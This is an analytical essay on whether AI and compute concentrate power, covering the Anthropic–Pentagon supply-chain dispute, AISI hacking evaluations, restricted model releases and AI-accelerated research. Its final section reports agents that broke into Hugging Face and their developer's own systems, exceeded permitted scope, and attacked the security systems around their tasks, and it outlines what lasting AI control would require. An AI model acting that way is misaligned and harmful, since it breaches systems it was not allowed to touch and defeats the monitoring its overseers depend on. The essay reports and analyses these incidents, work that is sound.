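In 2026 Anthropic's control of its model came into conflict with the legal power of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains most of the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

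That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

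For the department's supporters, the issue was reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical military AI makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A commander might not know whether a system would work, or whether he was allowed to use it, when he needed it most.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because they treat the company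 as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March. The department cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems, but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

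The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled the other designation unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the ban on contractors' unrelated business went beyond the law, although the department was free to choose its own suppliers.

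On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. The judges had "no quarrel" with the conclusions reached in San Francisco but held that the law they were applying did not require a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of danger the law was meant to address.

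The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. The panel delayed the ruling's effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), though it had already refused to suspend the designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

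### What each side could compel

Anthropic was able to refuse to sign despite the department's threats. It could also train limits into future models before delivering them, a possibility that worried the appeals court. But it could not switch off the version of Claude that the department already had. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door. If Anthropic had run the model on its own machines, it could have blocked the department's account. But the department got Claude through other companies' platforms, so Anthropic had given up that control before the dispute began.

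The department could stop buying from Anthropic and make its contractors stop using Claude in their work for the department, but it could not get Anthropic's permission for the two disputed uses. It never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government could have used the Act to force Anthropic to provide an unrestricted Claude.

On those two uses, the department's power over Anthropic was close to zero by Dahl's measure. Anthropic had no more power over the department, which could use another company's model. The department did get Anthropic to drop most of its other restrictions, and it could better withstand a break. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, while Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Nearly all of the department's leverage was ordinary institutional power that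 came from law and from being a very large customer.

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" about AI and concentrated power. They worry that a company controlling indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to governments, but in this case most of the pressure came from the government. The dispute is perhaps more relevant to the argument about coups without soldiers. A supplier that refuses to let its model run autonomous weapons limits a ruler somewhat as a soldier does by refusing to fire, but the refusal matters much less if several other suppliers are willing to provide theirs.

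### An outage is not a threat

On 20 October 2025 a software fault in Amazon's cloud disrupted a large group of data centres in Virginia for about 15 hours. Services that failed included Snapchat, Signal and those of several British banks. The outage showed that many organisations depended on Amazon, but it did not lead any of them to do what Amazon wanted. To control a customer through that dependence, Amazon would have to make a demand of that particular customer and convince it that Amazon would cut off its service if it refused.

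Suppose Ana's payment company tells her to accept higher fees or lose her account. Finding a replacement would take three weeks and cost her 3,000 in lost sales. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the company means it, refusing costs her on average

0.4 × 3,000 = 1,200

so she should accept any increase that costs her less than 1,200. If she keeps a second company's card reader in a drawer, she might lose only 100 before she gets it working. She should then accept only an increase that costs her less than 40.

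An accidental outage can reveal the 3,000, but not the 40%. A provider that cuts off a customer loses that customer's fees and may frighten other customers into leaving, as Microsoft found with the International Criminal Court. Both effects make its threats to cut off access harder to believe. A sanctions order makes them easier to believe, because the provider would break the law by continuing to serve the customer.

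### Threats that nobody hears about

If a customer accepts a payment company's higher fees to avoid being cut off, the company never cuts off access and no newspaper reports the case. Published cut-offs are therefore a biased sample of providers' threats. Suppose providers make 100 serious threats in a year. In 80 cases the customer gives in. In the other 20 the provider cuts off the customer, and five of them then give in. Someone who reads only about the 20 cut-offs would conclude that refusing service works 25% of the time, but the threats worked 85% of the time.

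Unreported failures could bias the sample the other way. If customers also ignored 200 threats that providers never carried out, only 85 of 300 threats (28%) worked. Nobody has counted either kind of unreported case for cloud or AI services. The Cursor dispute would probably have gone unreported if OpenAI had negotiated in private, because it ended in an agreement without a cut-off.

Contracts could fill part of this gap. Some of Amazon's customers presumably arranged a second supplier after the 2025 outage. If they later got better terms from Amazon than similar customers without a second supplier, their earlier dependence had probably given Amazon bargaining power over them, even though it never threatened anybody. Researchers would need access to confidential contracts, and would have to allow for better-run companies possibly being the ones that both arrange second suppliers and bargain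 harder.

### Technology, contract or law

In every case the technology made the refusal possible, but it seldom decided whether the refusal happened.

| Case | What mainly decided whether access ended | What the target did |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT and Iran | Law | Accepted nuclear limits in 2015, under many other sanctions |
| Starlink in Crimea | Musk's control of the service | Failed in that attack, then tried again |
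| Prosecutor's email | Law | Changed provider, while the court kept its warrant |
| Israeli unit | Contract, after press reports | Moved its data |
| Nayara Energy | European law | Sued and regained access |
| AI chips for China | Law | Found partial substitutes |
| Cursor | Contract | Reached a new agreement |
| Anthropic | Law, after contract talks failed | Kept its two limits and sued |

By this rough count, law was the deciding factor in five of the eight cases, contract in two and control of the technology in one. Some of these judgements are debatable. Microsoft cut off Nayara in India, where European sanctions had no legal force, so the company's own caution mattered too. The proportions are also a poor guide to refusals in general, because most commercial threats, unlike sanctions and lawsuits, leave no public record.

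The five legal cases mostly fit the reinforcement claim. Governments that already had authority over banks, chip makers and software companies used it to reach people far outside their borders. In the cases decided by contract, companies enforced terms they had already negotiated. Cutting off access often achieved little, since most targets found another provider or carried on without one.

Starlink is the best case for the distinctive-capacity claim. SpaceX had no army and no authority over Ukraine's navy, yet Musk's refusal helped to stop a military operation, which an equally rich man without satellites could not have done. But Musk controlled Starlink because he owned the company, and the owner of the only ferry to an island could refuse to carry soldiers in much the same way. The case therefore can't separate the power of a network position from the power of owning something scarce.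 The two would be easier to tell apart if Ukraine had been able to choose between two satellite companies of similar size, because SpaceX would then have had the same wealth and property but much less ability to stop the attack.

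## Tests of AI systems with more compute and wider access

Money could not have bought Ukraine a second satellite network in time for its attack. But people can do most of what AI systems do, and a rich organisation can hire them. An AI system therefore gives its holder a distinctive capacity only if it does something the same money could not get from staff. The best evidence on this comes from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how well AI models given different amounts of compute attack simulated networks, and estimated how long human experts would need.

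### Twenty hours of an expert's work

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and had completed AISI's second simulated network for the first time.

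These results depended heavily on the token budget. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and no model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI also used shorter hacking tasks to estimate the longest task a model could complete with an 80% success rate, measuring length by how long the task would take an expert.

| | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
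|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| The best models | 2 hours | 14 hours |

AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra compute. In these figures, the best models' lead grows from 80 minutes to 10 hours with extra compute. But as a ratio, the lead grows only from 3 to 3.5, so most of the increase comes from the best models starting ahead. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain, because the longest task in the set was 12 hours long in May.

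*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds no consistent trend in how much models gain from each extra token. However, it finds that newer models keep improving up to larger token budgets, which may be most of what AISI observed. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it runs to perform as well. An organisation with a weaker model can therefore partly catch up by using more compute on each task, but this is expensive.

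Using more tokens brings diminishing returns, because each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, an organisation that could use a thousand times as many tokens as its rival on each task would have a success rate about 54 points higher, unless the gain per doubling shrank.

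On a benchmark of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes. An agent trying to talk a general into joining a coup would get much less feedback of this kind. So the gains in hacking may be a poor guide to how much extra compute helps an agent gain power over people.

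### Hiring people instead

Anyone who can afford 20 hours of an expert's time can get the same work done without AI. In AISI's earlier tests, an attempt with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If a longer attempt with a newer model cost $100 and succeeded three times in ten, each success would cost about $330, compared with $2,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. AI would be much cheaper, but a rich organisation could easily afford the expert.

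Hiring becomes harder when the work is large and urgent. Checking 5,000 such networks for weaknesses within a week would take 2,500 experts working 40 hours each, and there may not be that many for hire at any price. An organisation with enough chips could do it with a small staff. Experts can also refuse work they consider wrong, or warn the people it would harm. The organisation with chips would therefore have three advantages over one that hires experts: speed, scale and the absence of people who might object, as in the argument about coups without soldiers.

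But defenders can use the same models. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig's argument that securing a system now means using more tokens to find its flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. If Breunig is right, the richer side usually wins and compute mainly turns money into security or successful attacks, which would support the reinforcement claim.

### What the simulated network leaves out

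AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders and lacks common security tools. It also faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

*RangeFactory* (2026) tested AI agents on 1,148 simulated networks. The agents were substantially more successful at breaking in than at extending the attack from machine to machine.

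OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems considerably more capable. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. But Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, because breaking one program is easier than defeating everything that protects a large organisation.

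Even a successful attack shows only *power to*, because none of these tests included an owner whom the attacker could pressure, for instance into paying a ransom.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

A capable model gives its developer a larger advantage if nobody else can use it. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 alongside a cybersecurity project called Glasswing, but held the model back from general release because the company considered it too powerful.

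OpenAI restricted Astra differently. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model broadly on 3 September but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, was to get access later. Ordinary customers therefore got a model that refuses much of what it can do. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though other safeguards may catch some of the rest.

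These gaps are the most direct form of a distinctive capacity, because when a developer withholds a model, no amount of money buys access to it. Two companies with equal wealth and equally good lawyers then differ in what they can do because of their computing. As with Starlink, the advantage rests on owning something scarce, but a general model can do almost any task that people do at a computer, while a satellite network does one job.

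The gaps seem to have lasted weeks or a few months. By 13 May, about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. Anthropic kept a lead because it had a better version by then, but it was no longer the only company with the original ability. Its private lead must also have begun before the announcement.

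The best clue to when OpenAI's staff gained access to Astra is its researchers' spending on AI, which rose steeply in late July. Willison guesses that access began then, five or six weeks before the model's release. OpenAI used part of that time to strengthen safeguards, so the delay doesn't measure its lead over competitors. Open-weight models trail closed ones by longer, about four months.

A lead of a few weeks would rarely be enough to entrench a company, but it might be enough to find flaws that victims take years to repair, and that advantage could outlast the lead. None of these sources describes a developer using a private model to make anyone do something against their will, so the gaps are evidence only that developers could do so.

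### Does a lead in compute feed on itself?

A short lead would matter much more if the leader could use its AI to build better AI and so pull further ahead. AI companies have begun to publish measurements of this, but most of them count activity. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and each engineer adds about eight times as much code as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It does not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

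In August, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). But over the previous six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

More activity doesn't mean equally fast progress. Suppose writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The team now needs

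0.5 / 8 + 0.5 ≈ 0.56

of the time it needed before, so it works about 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, people's review of the code has become the slowest step. The company's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

All these figures come from the companies, which have mixed incentives because fast progress attracts investors but also supports calls for restraint. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its measurements the same weekend its chief scientist asked the industry to slow down. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's earlier evidence in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found no problem with how Anthropic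 presented that evidence, but recommended surveying more staff, with better questions, and publishing other indicators.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI research could go on speeding up without more people or more chips. Their measure of AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose a company finds a training method that is 1% more efficient. On their rough figures:

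1. The better method raises the company's AI by about 0.065 points on the index.
2. Each point makes research about 9% more productive, so productivity rises by about 0.59%.
3. Efficiency eventually rises in proportion to research effort, which gives a further gain of about 0.59%.

Each gain therefore leads to another 0.59 times as large. A first gain of 100 grows to a total of 100 / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 244, and then the process fades. The loop would sustain itself only if each point raised research productivity by about 15%, because 0.065 × 15 is roughly 1.

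The 9% is the weakest number. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between a model released in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point raised productivity by only 4.4%. Even a twofold gain is more than Anthropic claims for its research as a whole. But recent points may have raised productivity more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each raised it by 19%, and the loop would already sustain itself.

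The loop could also weaken as it runs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. AI might also get better at research tasks that are easy to check, but not at much else. Two of the *Economics* paper's researchers discuss such limits in a note for METR (2026). They do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

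An acceleration across the industry would not necessarily widen one company's lead, because its rivals would have the same loop. But it could make a lead of the same length matter more. Suppose a rival is always two months behind, and the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. The leader's systems can then do tasks 1.4 times as long as the rival's. If the doubling time falls to one month, they can do tasks four times as long. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power in this way.

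Access to chips may determine who benefits if agents make research labour plentiful, because the chips to run experiments would then become the scarce input. OpenAI expects something similar. In 2024 about 90% of its research compute went to experiments and other work that never became part of a released model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Its chips also seem easy to reassign. When it restricted work on Astra in August, other models within a week took up about 85% of the compute this freed.

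So far this evidence fits the reinforcement claim best, since the loop mainly helps companies that already have chips. But the evidence can't separate the effect of compute from that of money, because the leading companies' staff also doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, so it temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused some training for two weeks. In a separate AISI test that began the same month, agents from two developers went beyond the permitted scope 19 times, and OpenAI says its model was responsible for two of these cases. The agents gained unauthorised access in these incidents, but they were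 far from having lasting control. For lasting control, they would have had to keep their access after people discovered it, make somebody act differently, and keep running when their owner wanted them to stop, which is hard for an agent that needs its owner's machines.

The break-in at Hugging Face showed what OpenAI's system could do, but it was not evidence that OpenAI had power over Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not wanted the break-in and lost training time as a result. A system's abilities add to its owner's power only as far as the owner can direct them, and in *Control Inversion* Aguirre doubts that owners will remain able to do so.

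Companies are trying to keep that direction with monitoring and training. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, and its monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their actions before they took effect, or more than 20,000 in the month. OpenAI built a test in which a model given very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This was one test by the company that sells Astra, and it doesn't show that the model follows its instructions in other kinds of work.
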